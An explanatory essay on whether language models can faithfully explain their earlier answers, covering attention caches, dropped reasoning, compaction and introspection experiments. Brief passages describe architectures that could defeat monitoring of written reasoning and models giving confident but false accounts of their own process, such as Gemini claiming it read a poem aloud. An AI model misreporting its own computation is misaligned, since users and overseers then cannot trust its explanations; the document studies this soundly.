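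A network can guess the final answer in its early layers without breaking the layer-order rule, which limits only what a layer can read. Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many loosely associated facts at once, including the final answer, and that higher layers then select among them. When they disrupted the early recall, the probability of the correct answer fell, and the effect was stronger in the weaker model and on longer questions. So the early guess seems to contribute to the answer. They acknowledge that the method is noisy in low layers, but the reversal for four-step questions in Llama remained when they filtered for noise.

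If asked how it got to Yoko Ono, a model could say that it first identified the performer as John Lennon. That explanation would be true if the model had followed the process that Biran and colleagues describe, but false if it had recalled Yoko Ono directly from the word "Imagine", even if "Lennon" had also appeared somewhere in its activations.

More general evidence also suggests that depth is scarce. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture*, a post on looped models, cites a finding that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without written reasoning. The post adds that the experiments had several confounders and the exact number is uncertain.

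These experiments suggest that to explain itself, a model has to find a stored result, relate it to the question and put it into words, all in the layers above the one that produced the result. However, none of the experiments involved asking a model for an explanation.

### Designs that send results back down

The layer-order rule holds for the standard architecture, but developers can change it. Huang and colleagues built a model that keeps a vector from a high layer at each token and feeds it into the layers of the next token, so even the bottom layer can use high-level results from the previous token. In models with 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters, this improved predictions for the same amount of training computation and made generation only 9% slower. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a related design. Because each token passes its state to the next, the longest chain of unwritten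 steps can grow with the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues consider a scaled-up version especially worrying for monitoring that relies on reading a model's reasoning. The same change could help a model explain itself, because its lower layers could read earlier results from near the top of the network.

Looped transformers depart less from the standard design. They run the same layers several times before producing a token, which adds depth at that token but, according to the post on Astra, passes no extra state from one token to the next. If each loop has its own cache entries, the same rule holds, with each run of a layer counted as a separate layer. If an early loop could read entries that a late loop wrote at earlier tokens, information would flow from higher layers to lower ones.

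The distinction came up in the news in September 2026, when reports described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that figure covers a whole response rather than a single token, it limits how many steps the model can chain together without writing them down. The figure doesn't show which of Astra's layers can read which cache entries.

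## When part of the record is gone

So far, the passes that write an explanation have had the whole conversation and a complete cache. In deployed systems, they often have less. Losing the cache does little harm while the text survives, because the server can rebuild the cache from the text. Losing text is worse, because the server can't rebuild the cache entries that depended on it.

### Reasoning that disappears between turns

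Most current chatbots write out their working before they answer. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of this reasoning, depending on the problem. The user sees a summary or nothing.

Many systems delete this working when the next turn begins. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* describes how this happens in Alibaba's Qwen-3. The chat template, which is the code that turns a conversation into the text a model reads, keeps only the reasoning that comes after the user's latest message. The model therefore keeps its reasoning while it calls tools such as a search engine, but loses it when the user writes again, even if the user is asking why it answered as it did.

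Developers have been moving away from this rule, as shown in Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Thought Signatures*, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* and OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models. Fireworks AI's *thinking history* gives the settings for other models with downloadable weights, which the company tests against the official templates.

| Developer | Drops earlier turns' reasoning by default | Keeps it by default |
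|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku up to 4.5, Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6 | Later Haiku, Opus and Sonnet models, all Fable and Mythos models |
| OpenAI | Models before GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 |
| Google | Models before Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash onwards, if the developer sends it back |
| DeepSeek | V4, in conversations without tools | V4, in conversations with tools |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 and 5.2 | GLM 5.3 |
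| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | Qwen 3.8 27B |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.7 Code |

Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.6, which came in between, let the developer choose.

DeepSeek's sample code asks V4 whether 9.11 or 9.8 is greater, then goes on to an unrelated question. Suppose the user asks "why?" instead. V4 has written some reasoning and then its answer, 9.8. The server leaves the reasoning out of the next turn, so what remains is:

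- the first question, with the same cache entries as before;
- the words of the answer, with new cache entries;
- the word "why?".

The cached keys and values for the first question can be reused because the reasoning came after it. Those for the answer have to be recomputed, since the answer's tokens attended to the reasoning. The network processes the answer again, this time directly after the question, just as if someone else had typed it. The new keys and values therefore come from a computation that goes from the question to the answer without the reasoning, and that computation didn't produce the answer.

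Once the reasoning is gone, nobody can rebuild the answer's original cache entries from the remaining text. The old cache therefore contained information that the text lacks, and the server has discarded that cache. V4 can still give the correct argument that 9.8 is greater because 0.80 is more than 0.11, but it has no record of whether it first favoured 9.11.

TokenFeed's *qwen36 knows what it was thinking if you let it* gives a second-hand report of a Reddit user's test of this. The user asked Qwen3.6 to think of two 20-digit numbers, reveal one, and give the other on the next turn. The model gave the second number when its reasoning was kept, but when the reasoning was dropped, it confidently replied that there was no second number. This is one person's experiment, but a new guess would almost certainly be wrong, because the visible text gives no clue to the 20 random digits. The success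 shows only that the model can reread its own words, which any reader with the same text could do.

Keeping the reasoning doesn't help if a different model takes over. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so a conversation that switches from Fable to Opus continues without it. The switch can happen without the user choosing it, for example when one model refuses a request and the system passes it to another. If the user then asks why it gave an earlier answer, the second model has to explain another model's answer from the visible text. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within a family, so GPT-5.6 can't read GPT-5.5's reasoning.

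The application also has to send the reasoning back. OpenAI treats each request as independent, so a developer who doesn't let the company store responses has to resend every item of the earlier output, including the encrypted reasoning. Otherwise, the next turn starts without that reasoning.

Users can't easily check an explanation against the original reasoning either, because Anthropic returns only a summary of that reasoning, written by a different model. The model that did the reasoning never receives this summary. When the explanation and the summary disagree, the summary may be inaccurate.

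### Summaries, notes and other agents' reports

When a long conversation fills the context window, many systems replace the older part with something shorter, which OpenAI and xAI call compaction. OpenAI uses an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". According to an OpenAI guide quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, this one item replaces the model's answers, its reasoning, and its tool calls and their results, while the user's messages stay word for word. xAI's *Context Compaction* describes a similar item that drops lengthy tool output.

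OpenAI's documentation uses a trip to Kyoto as an example. Suppose the model has planned the trip, the system has compacted the conversation, and the user asks why the plan starts in the east of the city. The user's original request is still there in full. The opening hours the model looked up, the hotels it rejected and the wording of the plan survive only as far as the compacted item includes them. OpenAI calls this item a summary that the model produces, which suggests that it contains text and not the old keys and values. If so, the network computes new cache entries from the summary, and they can't include any intermediate result that the summary leaves out.

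The model also writes the summary after making the decision, so the summary can misstate the reasons, just as an explanation can. Once the original text is gone, later passes have nothing to correct the summary with. Because the item is encrypted, the user can't tell whether a bad explanation comes from an inaccurate summary or from the model misreading an accurate one.

A new session starts with an empty cache. Some applications save notes from one session, such as "chose the smaller database because the data fits in memory", and insert them into the next. A model that reads this note can repeat the reason, which may well be right. But the cache entries for the note come from reading it, and they would be the same if someone else had written it.

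Reports from other agents have the same limitation. Suppose a coding agent hands part of a job to a second agent, which deletes a function and sends back a two-line report. When the user asks why the function is gone, the first agent has only that report and whatever it can see in the code. Even if both agents run on the same model, the computation behind the deletion took place in a separate conversation with its own cache. If the first agent answers "I removed it because", it is therefore giving a secondhand account.

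### Networks that store less

Even when all the text is in place, many networks keep less of their earlier computation than Llama 3.1 8B does, because the cache takes up so much memory.

**Sliding windows.** In Gemma 3 4B, only layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 attend to the whole text, and the other layers attend to the most recent 1,024 tokens. Suppose a user asks about an answer 2,000 tokens back. If layer 20 wrote an intermediate result there, a token of the explanation can't read it directly until layer 24, whereas in Llama it could do so at layer 21. It can directly read results from layers below 30, but not from layer 30 or above. Tokens in between can pass those later results along, but each step covers fewer than 1,024 tokens and uses up a layer.

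In Llama, query heads in the same layer share keys and values. Qasim and colleagues also list designs in which several layers share them, and Google's small Gemma 3n models do this in their upper layers. Sharing across layers limits what a later token can retrieve from earlier ones. If layers 17 to 32 of a network all reused the keys and values of layer 16, the cache would hold nothing that layer 16 or any higher layer had computed at an earlier token. Layers 17 to 32 could still attend to earlier tokens, but only through keys and values computed from what entered layer 16.

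**Compression.** DeepSeek's V2 model stores one short vector per layer and expands it into keys and values when needed, which cut its cache by 93.3%, according to Qasim and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, uses the same method. It stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 7,168 in its residual stream. Training determines what the short vector keeps, so details that would matter only for an accurate account of the computation may be lost, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

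**Sparse selection.** DeepSeek-V3.2 also has a small scoring network that rates all earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The other entries stay in memory, and the network may select them for a later token. An explanation loses the weak contributions of many low-rated tokens. This loss is probably small, because DeepSeek trained the scorer to imitate full attention. It would matter if, when the model processed the word "why", the scorer left out the entry where the relevant result was stored.

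**Eviction.** Some serving programs delete entries when memory runs short, often choosing those that have received little attention so far. This is a poor criterion for explanations, because an earlier step's entries may only become useful when someone asks about that step. When Qasim and colleagues tested five eviction methods, only 5% to 28% of the output tokens matched those produced with the full cache. Token matching can overstate the difference, since one changed word can alter everything after it, but the models' probabilities also changed substantially.

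**Fixed-size states.** Linear-attention layers and the related state-space layers keep no separate entry for each token. In the simplest version, a head stores one matrix *S* and adds each new token to it:

*S<sub>t</sub>* = *S<sub>t−1</sub>* + *v<sub>t</sub>* *k<sub>t</sub>*<sup>T</sup>

To read from the matrix, the head multiplies it by a query *q*, which gives Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*k<sub>j</sub>* · *q*) *v<sub>j</sub>*. If all the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, the query *q* = *k<sub>j</sub>* returns exactly *v<sub>j</sub>*. But at most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can all be at right angles. After thousands of tokens, many keys overlap, and a query for one value also brings back parts of others.

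Qwen3.6 is a current example. SGLang, which makes software for running models, describes it as a hybrid that uses Gated Delta Networks. These layers handle the overlap by erasing what they stored under a similar key before they write a new value. They also multiply the old matrix by a factor between 0 and 1 at each token. If that factor stayed at 0.99, an entry would shrink to 0.7% of its original strength after 500 tokens, although the network can keep the factor closer to 1 depending on the text. An explanation that draws on these layers has to work from a blend of the past, and the state at a particular token may no longer be separable. Qwen3.6 also has some ordinary attention layers, which still hold an entry for every token.

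### When the reasoning was never text

Researchers have also built models that reason in vectors instead of words. At each reasoning step, such a model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of sampling a token. It writes an answer only after several of these steps. The steps leave keys and values in the cache but no text in the conversation. A server could regenerate these entries by running the same steps again from the question. If a provider dropped them between turns, as some drop written reasoning, and didn't regenerate them, the model would have only the question and the answer.

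In *SCIT* (August 2026), Ding, Huang and Yang tested whether the answer depends on these entries. In one example, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, so she has 13 left. In a second problem, the number of red balls left is 11. The researchers ran both problems, copied cache entries from the second run into the first, and let the first continue. If the copied entries carry the 11, the model should add Alice's 8 blue balls and answer 19.

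Ding and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2, a small, old model, that takes six steps in vectors. When they replaced all the values from those steps, the model ranked the predicted answer first among four candidates in nearly every case. Replacing the values in just the ninth and tenth of its twelve layers worked 88% to 91% of the time, while replacing those in the last two layers worked 2% to 3% of the time. Replacing the keys alone, or the vector that the model was about to feed back in, worked much less often than replacing all the values. Replacing only the last position worked 20% of the time, but replacing the last three worked 98% of the time, so the information was spread over several steps. When the researchers inserted late-layer values from an unrelated problem, the original answer came first only 21% of the time.

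In this model, the answer depended on cached values holding intermediate work that appeared nowhere in the text. Their location also made them awkward to explain, because a later token that read them at layer 10 would have three layers left, counting that one, to put them into words.

Ding and colleagues make clear that the result doesn't generalize well. They trained three new models in a similar way, and all three solved the problems accurately, but replacing the same late-layer values succeeded only 5% to 14% of the time. In larger models, based on Llama 3 8B, replacing the entries from the vector steps never produced the predicted answer, while replacing the entries for the question did so in 97% to 100% of cases, even before the first vector step had run. Erasing the question's entries afterwards destroyed the answer, but erasing those from the vector steps did not.

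The larger models may have finished the calculation while reading the question, or they may have gone back to the question's entries when they answered. The experiments can't distinguish the two. Either way, the information that decided these models' answers was not stored in the vectors between question and answer, though those vectors look like the obvious record of the reasoning.

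## Reading a stored state, recomputing it, or inferring it from the text

A model can explain an answer correctly without reading anything it stored. Suppose Llama says that six months after August is February, and the user asks how it got there. Llama replies that August is month 8, that 8 + 6 = 14, and that month 14 is February. This is right, since the network did compute a 14. But Llama could have arrived at this explanation in at least four ways:

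- It could read the stored state. A token of the explanation attends to the cache entries from layer 19 up, which can include the 14.
- It could recompute the result. The passes that write the explanation add 8 and 6 again, using the same weights.
- It could infer the step from the visible text. Anyone who knows the order of the months can see that adding 8 and 6 is a natural way to get from August to February.
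- It could repeat something it learned in training, such as an article saying that language models turn months into numbers and add them.

A wrong answer makes the differences easier to see. If Llama answers "March", a reader can't tell whether it added wrongly and got 15 or added correctly and then turned 14 into the wrong month. A stored 14 would show that the error came after the addition. Recomputing might show this too, but only if it repeats the original computation. If Llama got 15 the first time and gets 14 the second time, it will identify the wrong step as the source of the error.

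An experimenter can test whether the model reads a stored state by changing the stored 14 to a 15 while leaving the text alone. If the explanation changes to match, the model was using the stored state. To distinguish recomputing from inferring, the experimenter can give the same text to a model with different weights and see whether it explains the answer equally well. A model may also mix the routes, for example by reading a stored 8 and adding the 6 again.

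### Who else could give the same explanation?

Suppose the conversation stops just after the user's question, and someone other than the original model has to write the explanation.

| Who writes the explanation | Can it read the original states? | Can it recompute with the same weights? | Can it infer from the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | Yes, those in the cache | Yes | Yes |
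| A fresh copy of the same model | Yes, after rebuilding the cache | Yes | Yes |
| A different model | No, it builds its own | No | Yes |
| A person with only the transcript | No | No | Yes |
| An outsider who holds the weights | Yes, with the right tools | Yes, by running the model | Yes |

All five could also repeat general facts about how models work.

When another server loads a fresh copy of the same weights and processes every token of the conversation, it builds the same keys and values as the server that wrote the answer, apart from rounding. The copy is therefore equally well placed to explain the answer, even though it wasn't running when the answer was written. If the provider has deleted the reasoning, neither the copy nor the original can use it.

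A different model also builds a cache from the transcript, but its entries hold the results of its own processing. Those entries may be a good guide to what the first model did if both models do the calculation in a similar way. Otherwise, the second model may confidently describe a computation the first model never performed.

The outsider with the weights can run the network again and record everything, including the attention weights and next-token probabilities that the cache doesn't keep. Even the original model can't do this. If a model gave A 60% and B 40% before the sampler picked B, the outsider can read off both numbers. Interpreting the other vectors takes much more work.

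Comşa and Shanahan point out that any language model could receive another model's conversation and continue it as if it had taken part, and that each turn could count as a new instance of the model. To reduce this problem, they asked their models to write something and report on it within a single response. This helps if a system deletes text or switches models between turns. Otherwise it makes little difference, because the model writes each token in a new pass even within one response, and the cache carries over between turns just as it does between tokens.

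In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Zakharova makes the stronger objection that introspection takes time and so needs a subject that persists, whereas the only continuity in current models is a written record that the system reads at each step. She compares a model's self-reports to a fictional character's diary, which can be full of introspection although the character doesn't exist. But her description leaves out the vectors computed at earlier positions, which later passes also use. Those vectors may not be enough to make a persisting subject. Still, a fresh copy can explain the answer as well as the original can, whether or not the two count as the same subject.

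### Is the earlier state "gone forever"?

Comşa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini wrote six rhyming lines and then listed six steps, including brainstorming, choosing a rhyme scheme and reading the poem aloud several times. It certainly hadn't read anything aloud, and Comşa and Shanahan concluded that it was most likely imitating how people describe writing. They allowed that some of the steps could loosely correspond to something in the network.

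In a forum discussion of the paper, one writer argued that the report couldn't be introspection in any case, because the model's internal state while writing the poem was "gone forever" and the model could know about it only through clues in the poem's words.

A commenter gave three replies. An earlier state that has ended can still affect a later report through what it left behind. Human mental states also end and leave traces in memory. In a language model, the tokens determine every internal state, so the network can recompute the same states.

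The writer retracted the claim, calling it false for modern transformers that use a cache, and apologized to Comşa and Shanahan. The writer still defended a narrower point about an idealized transformer that discards everything except the sampled token. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the oldest tokens drop out. The network then processes the poem after a different opening, which produces slightly different states, and the original states are lost.

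The narrower point is correct, and it also applies to systems that delete a model's reasoning between turns, but it holds only when text has been lost. If all the text is still there, an idealized transformer without a cache recomputes the same states at the same positions, and later tokens can attend to them. The original claim was therefore also wrong about transformers without a cache.

The same writer gave a better reason not to dismiss Gemini's list. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku considers several rhyming words before it writes a line and then works towards one of them, which is reasonably close to "brainstorming". If Gemini works like Haiku, part of its description could be true. But people also describe writing poems this way, so Gemini could have produced a true description by imitating theirs. The writer guessed that Gemini introspected little or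 not at all, because training doesn't reward it.

### "The cache is only an optimization"

A model writes the same text with or without a cache, apart from rounding. Some people conclude from this that the cache is only an optimization and the model has no memory of its earlier computation, but that doesn't follow.

A spreadsheet program can save the value of every cell or recalculate them all whenever someone opens the file. Either way, the total at the bottom is the same and depends on the cells above it. Similarly, a network without a cache recomputes the vectors at earlier positions, and later positions still attend to them. If an experimenter changes one of those vectors, the later text can change, whether the vector was stored or recomputed.

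Rebuilding the earlier positions differs from recomputing a result at a later one. When the server rebuilds the state at the end of the August question, the network processes the same text as the first time and gets the same 14. When the network adds 8 and 6 again at a token of the explanation, the context also includes the answer and the word "why". The answer may influence the new calculation, as a total already written at the bottom may influence someone checking a sum.

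The argument is right that the cache gives the model no information it couldn't recompute from the text. Whether to call this arrangement "memory" depends mostly on how one defines the word.

### Three definitions of introspection

Researchers disagree about whether a correct explanation counts as introspection, partly because they use the word differently. *Introspection in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, discusses limiting introspection to a single forward pass, because afterwards it is hard to separate what a model knows directly from what it infers from its own words. No explanation of an earlier answer could meet this rule, since the model always writes it in a later pass. The post also argues against the rule, on the grounds that a difficulty in measurement shouldn't decide what counts as introspection.

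Comşa and Shanahan propose a much weaker test. Under it, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They count a correct guess about temperature as introspective, because temperature affects the style of the text, which the model then judges.

Song and colleagues reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. If the person then correctly says that they have a fever, a causal chain links the fever to the report, but nobody would call this introspection. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, and they compare the model with an outsider who can use at most the same amount of computation and has no special knowledge of the situation. The model's access doesn't have to be perfectly reliable.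 Because the comparison is based on the amount of computation, a model doesn't gain privileged access merely by running on a faster chip.

Zakharova raises a similar objection to the temperature guess. A person who rereads their own paragraph about elephants and decides that they must have been anxious is judging text, and could judge someone else's paragraph the same way. She suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than they judge other models' output. Song and colleagues' experiment included this comparison.

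The experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini Flash models, all of which are now old. Each model wrote 567 sentences, three for each combination of nine prompts and 21 temperature settings from 0 to 2. The comparison included only sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below or 1.5 or above, which should have made the task easier. Each sentence was judged by the model that had just written it, by the same model in a separate prompt, and by the other models. This design can separate an advantage of still being in the original conversation from an advantage of sharing weights with the writer, but the experiment found neither.

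Besides accuracy and grounding, Lindsey's four criteria include internality, which requires the state to influence the report through a path inside the network and not through the model's own earlier words. A model fails this criterion if it can tell only from its own strange replies that it has been manipulated into misbehaving.

Lindsey's fourth criterion is metacognitive representation, which means that the model internally represents the state as a state. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the push. The report is accurate and the influence is internal, but the model may have recognized nothing about its own state before it said the word. Lindsey therefore asks models whether they notice an unexpected thought, so that the pushed word alone can't provide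 the answer. He says this gives only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations.

These definitions give different verdicts on the same explanations:

| Case | Comşa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku says it carried the 1 | No, it is inaccurate | No | No, it is inaccurate |
| A model says it is a transformer because it was trained to | No, there is no causal link | No, outsiders know this too | No, it isn't grounded |
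| A model guesses its temperature from its own sentence | Yes | No, any reader can do this | No, the link runs through the text |
| Llama reads a stored 14 and reports it | Yes | Only if outsiders do worse | Yes, if it also represents the 14 as part of its own computation |
| Llama adds again and reports 14 | Not as a report on the earlier state | Only if outsiders do worse | No, changing the earlier state wouldn't change the report |

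The last two rows matter most for explanations. If Llama adds again, the earlier 14 and the reported 14 have the same causes (the question and the weights), but the earlier one doesn't cause the report. The report then isn't grounded in the earlier state, even if it is far more accurate than any outsider's. Llama may also read the stored 14 and still have no privileged access, because an outsider can work out 8 + 6 with less computation. A reliable recomputation may be good enough for a user who wants the true reason for an answer, but it is less useful when the first computation made a mistake.

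Privileged access also depends on who counts as a third party. A fresh copy of the model can match any explanation the original gives, so if the copy counts, the original's only advantage is that it doesn't have to rebuild the cache. It would be odd to call that introspection, because the model would lose the ability whenever the server cleared the cache. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* avoids part of this problem by comparing a model with a *different* model that has the same resources and access to the first one's inputs and outputs. Under her definition, a model gains no privilege by just running itself and observing its output, since the other model could run it too.

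Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection either, because everything a language model does uses its internal states. A model that judges whether a review is positive must use its internal representation of the sentiment, but nobody thinks it is introspecting when it does. They compare introspection to a program that can obtain descriptions of its own values as well as use them. Like Lindsey, they require a representation of another representation, and they think that showing one exists will take evidence about the model's mechanism as well as its behavior. This requirement matters for claims about self-awareness, but a simpler mechanism can give a user a true and grounded explanation.

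### When the text was enough

In some experiments, models seem to read their internal states, but the visible text contains all the information they need. In one design, Ji-An and colleagues divide sentences into two groups by the activations each sentence produces in the model. In a fresh run, they show the model labeled examples and ask it to label new sentences. The model does better than chance, which looks like knowledge of its own activations.

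Singh and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 models and sentences about right and wrong actions. When they based the groups on a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label. For another version of the task, a simple classifier trained on the vectors that enter the first layer matched or beat the model's own predictions. The model could therefore have succeeded by using what the sentences in each group had in common.

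Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The experiment gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the true and false answers competed inside the network. The models then had to predict which of three levels each measurement fell into. For the strength of the true answer, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A classifier that saw only the vectors for "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt, scored 50% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be using something as simple as how common the names are.

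When a classifier does as well as a model, the model's success is no evidence that it read a stored state, because inference from the text explains that success equally well. The classifier's result doesn't prove that the model worked in the same way, however. Llama's explanation of "February" is also no evidence of reading a stored state, because inference from the text explains it equally well.

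### What do shared weights add?

If a model has an advantage over other readers, one likely source is that it can recompute what it did. *Looking Inward* (2025), by Binder, Chua and colleagues, reports that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models predicted their own behavior better than a second model did, even though the second model was trained on the first one's actual behavior. Comşa and Shanahan note that the advantage was small and held only for short tasks. Singh and colleagues observe that the models may have made their predictions by simulating their own forward pass. *Me, Myself, and π* tests more recent models on a wider set of tasks and also reports that they predict their own behavior better than their peers do.

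Predicting behavior is easier than explaining it. Li, Guo and colleagues tried the harder task in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, where they trained models to describe what happens inside a network. They kept one copy of the network fixed as the target and trained a separate model, the explainer, which could start from the target's weights or from a different model.

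In their main experiment, the target was Llama 3.1 8B. The explainer received a vector from one of the target's layers and had to describe the kind of text that activates that direction, such as "city names". To score a description, the researchers had another model use it to predict where the direction would be active, then correlated those predictions with the real activations. A perfect correlation would score 100.

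When the vectors were complete activations from ordinary text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7 at explaining its own activations, while Qwen3-8B scored 21.1 at explaining them. Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times larger, scored only 12.6. Llama 3.1 8B also needed less training to explain itself. With 0.8% of the data, it had reached 71% of its final score on one measure, while Qwen3-8B had reached 35%.

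Much of the target's apparent privileged access comes from already being familiar with the format of the vectors, and a close relative of the target has that familiarity too. The older Llama 3 8B scored 49.3, statistically no different from the target's own score. The 70B model's score rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a matrix to translate the small model's vectors into the 70B model's format.

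The next two tasks asked what would change the target's answer. In one, the explainer had to predict the effect of patching, for example what happens to the completion of "Paris is the capital of" when the network receives part of its activations for "Rome is the capital of". In the other, the target had answered a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict the answer without the hint. The figures show how often the whole explanation was right:

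| Task | Model being explained | Llama as explainer | Qwen as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect of a patch | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Predicting the effect of a patch | Qwen | 54.1% | 64.0% |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint | Llama | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint | Qwen | 14.6% | 62.7% |

For patching, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. But even without the patched vector, Qwen was right about itself 59.9% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama explaining Qwen with the vector. Similarly, Llama scored 45.2% on itself without the vector, and Qwen scored 41.7% on Llama with it. So most of the advantage didn't come from reading the vector. The explainer probably did better because it shared the target's knowledge and habits.

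For hints, Qwen explained Llama much better than Llama explained itself, so Llama had no privileged access by Song and colleagues' definition. Li and colleagues emphasize that each model still explained itself better than it explained the other. They call this a different pattern of privileged access, which a stronger outside model can overcome. Their description is reasonable, but it is little help to a user deciding which model to ask about Llama's answers.

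The experiments also differ from an ordinary explanation. Training leaves the explainer with slightly different weights from the target it describes. The explainer receives a vector as if it were a word in its input, at the bottom of the network, so every layer can use it. In a conversation, a model has to find the right vector among thousands in its cache and can read it only at the appropriate layer and above. Untrained models also got only 3% to 5% right on the patching task. The results therefore show more about what a model can learn to explain than about what a chatbot does when a user asks it "why?".

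### When explanations follow a change in behavior

Training a model to explain its behavior can also change that behavior, and the explanations it learned may then be out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used this problem to test whether a model's explanations depend on its current weights. If they do, the model should describe its new behavior, whereas a model that merely repeats what it learned in training should keep describing its old behavior.

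Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change without a hint, using descriptions that were correct for the original model. They also penalized changes in its ordinary answers, but those answers still changed somewhat. When the correct explanations for the trained and original models differed, and the trained model's explanation could match only one, it matched the trained model's behavior 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for judgments of people's conduct and 63% for decisions to refuse a request.

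To check whether the new behavior was just easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained another copy of the original Qwen to explain the changed model. That copy was right 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model explaining itself. Even when Qwen was trained entirely on Llama's explanations, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, it described its own behavior better than Llama's.

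They also trained a model to answer nonsense questions, such as ones about invented crystals, without giving it any explanations for those questions, so it can't have memorized them. It still explained its answers correctly 90.5% of the time. A version that had never seen the nonsense questions could explain those answers only at chance level.

The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism. They took two prompts with the same hint but different answers and copied activations from one to the other, one layer and token position at a time. For each position, they measured how far the patch moved the model towards the other prompt's answer, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch:

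effect = (*s*<sub>patched</sub> − *s*<sub>receiving</sub>) / (*s*<sub>source</sub> − *s*<sub>receiving</sub>)

Here *s* is the network's score for the relevant output. They made the same measurement for the explanation by patching the same positions in a prompt that contained the original question and asked what would happen without the hint.

Across positions, the two effects had a correlation of *r* = 0.89, so the patches that changed the answer were largely the ones that changed the explanation. The correlation was 0.527 in a comparison model trained on the same explanations but without the penalty on changed behavior, and 0.20 in the original Qwen. Any two tasks that use the same question might share some early processing, but the much lower correlation in the original model shows that the training brought the two computations closer together.

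A correlation of 0.89 doesn't show that the model computes its answer and its explanation in exactly the same way, and a further test gave a weaker result. The researchers repeated the comparison using the answer the model would give without the hint, which is what the explanation has to predict. Patching from prompts where the hint mattered to prompts where it didn't moved this answer and the explanation together, but patching in the other direction did not. The researchers have no explanation for this difference. This test was also noisier because the two prompts no longer shared the patched tokens.

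It is also unclear when this kind of training works. The effect disappeared without the penalty, and also when the researchers trained only small add-on matrices. They proposed that the training works only if the explanations stay close to the model's current behavior. But at high learning rates the behavior moved far from those explanations, and the effect grew stronger.

More importantly, the model in these experiments hadn't answered anything yet. It read a question with a hint and predicted what it would say without the hint. It could do this by recomputation, running the relevant part of its usual computation on the new prompt, and a fresh copy of the model would do it equally well. After a real answer, the original computation is also available at earlier positions in the conversation. A model trained this way might read it there or run it again, and you can't tell which from a correct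 explanation, because either method could produce it.

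## Whether models consult their earlier intentions

In two experiments, researchers changed a model's stored state but not the text, and checked whether the model's report changed. They asked whether the model had meant to give its answer, which is a much simpler question than how it reached that answer.

Here, a model's "intention" is only what goes into the probabilities for the first token of its reply. Much of this is already in the cache before the reply begins, even if someone else then supplies the reply. Many systems let users or developers put text in the model's turn as if the model had written it, which is called prefilling. After a prefill, the cached state may favor one word while the conversation contains another, and a model that consulted that state could detect the mismatch.

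### Putting "bread" in Claude's mouth

Lindsey tested this on a range of Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He gave a model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word the sentence brought to mind. He prefilled the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

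This reply is no evidence that the model consulted a stored state. The model could tell from the transcript alone that bread has nothing to do with a crooked painting. It could also work out afresh what it would have said and notice that it wasn't "bread".

Lindsey therefore changed the state with a method he calls concept injection. To get a vector for bread, he recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. He then added the bread vector to the residual stream at the tokens of the sentence about the painting. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but the state before the reply now contained something about bread.

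He did this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, at several layers and five strengths, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply disowned the prefilled word. He compared three conditions:

- no injection;
- injection of the concept that matched the prefilled word;
- injection of the concept for some other random word, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

Injecting the matching concept made Claude Opus 4.1 deny significantly less often that it had meant to say the word, but only when the injection was within a certain range of layers. With the concept of bread injected, the model could reply that it had meant to say "bread".

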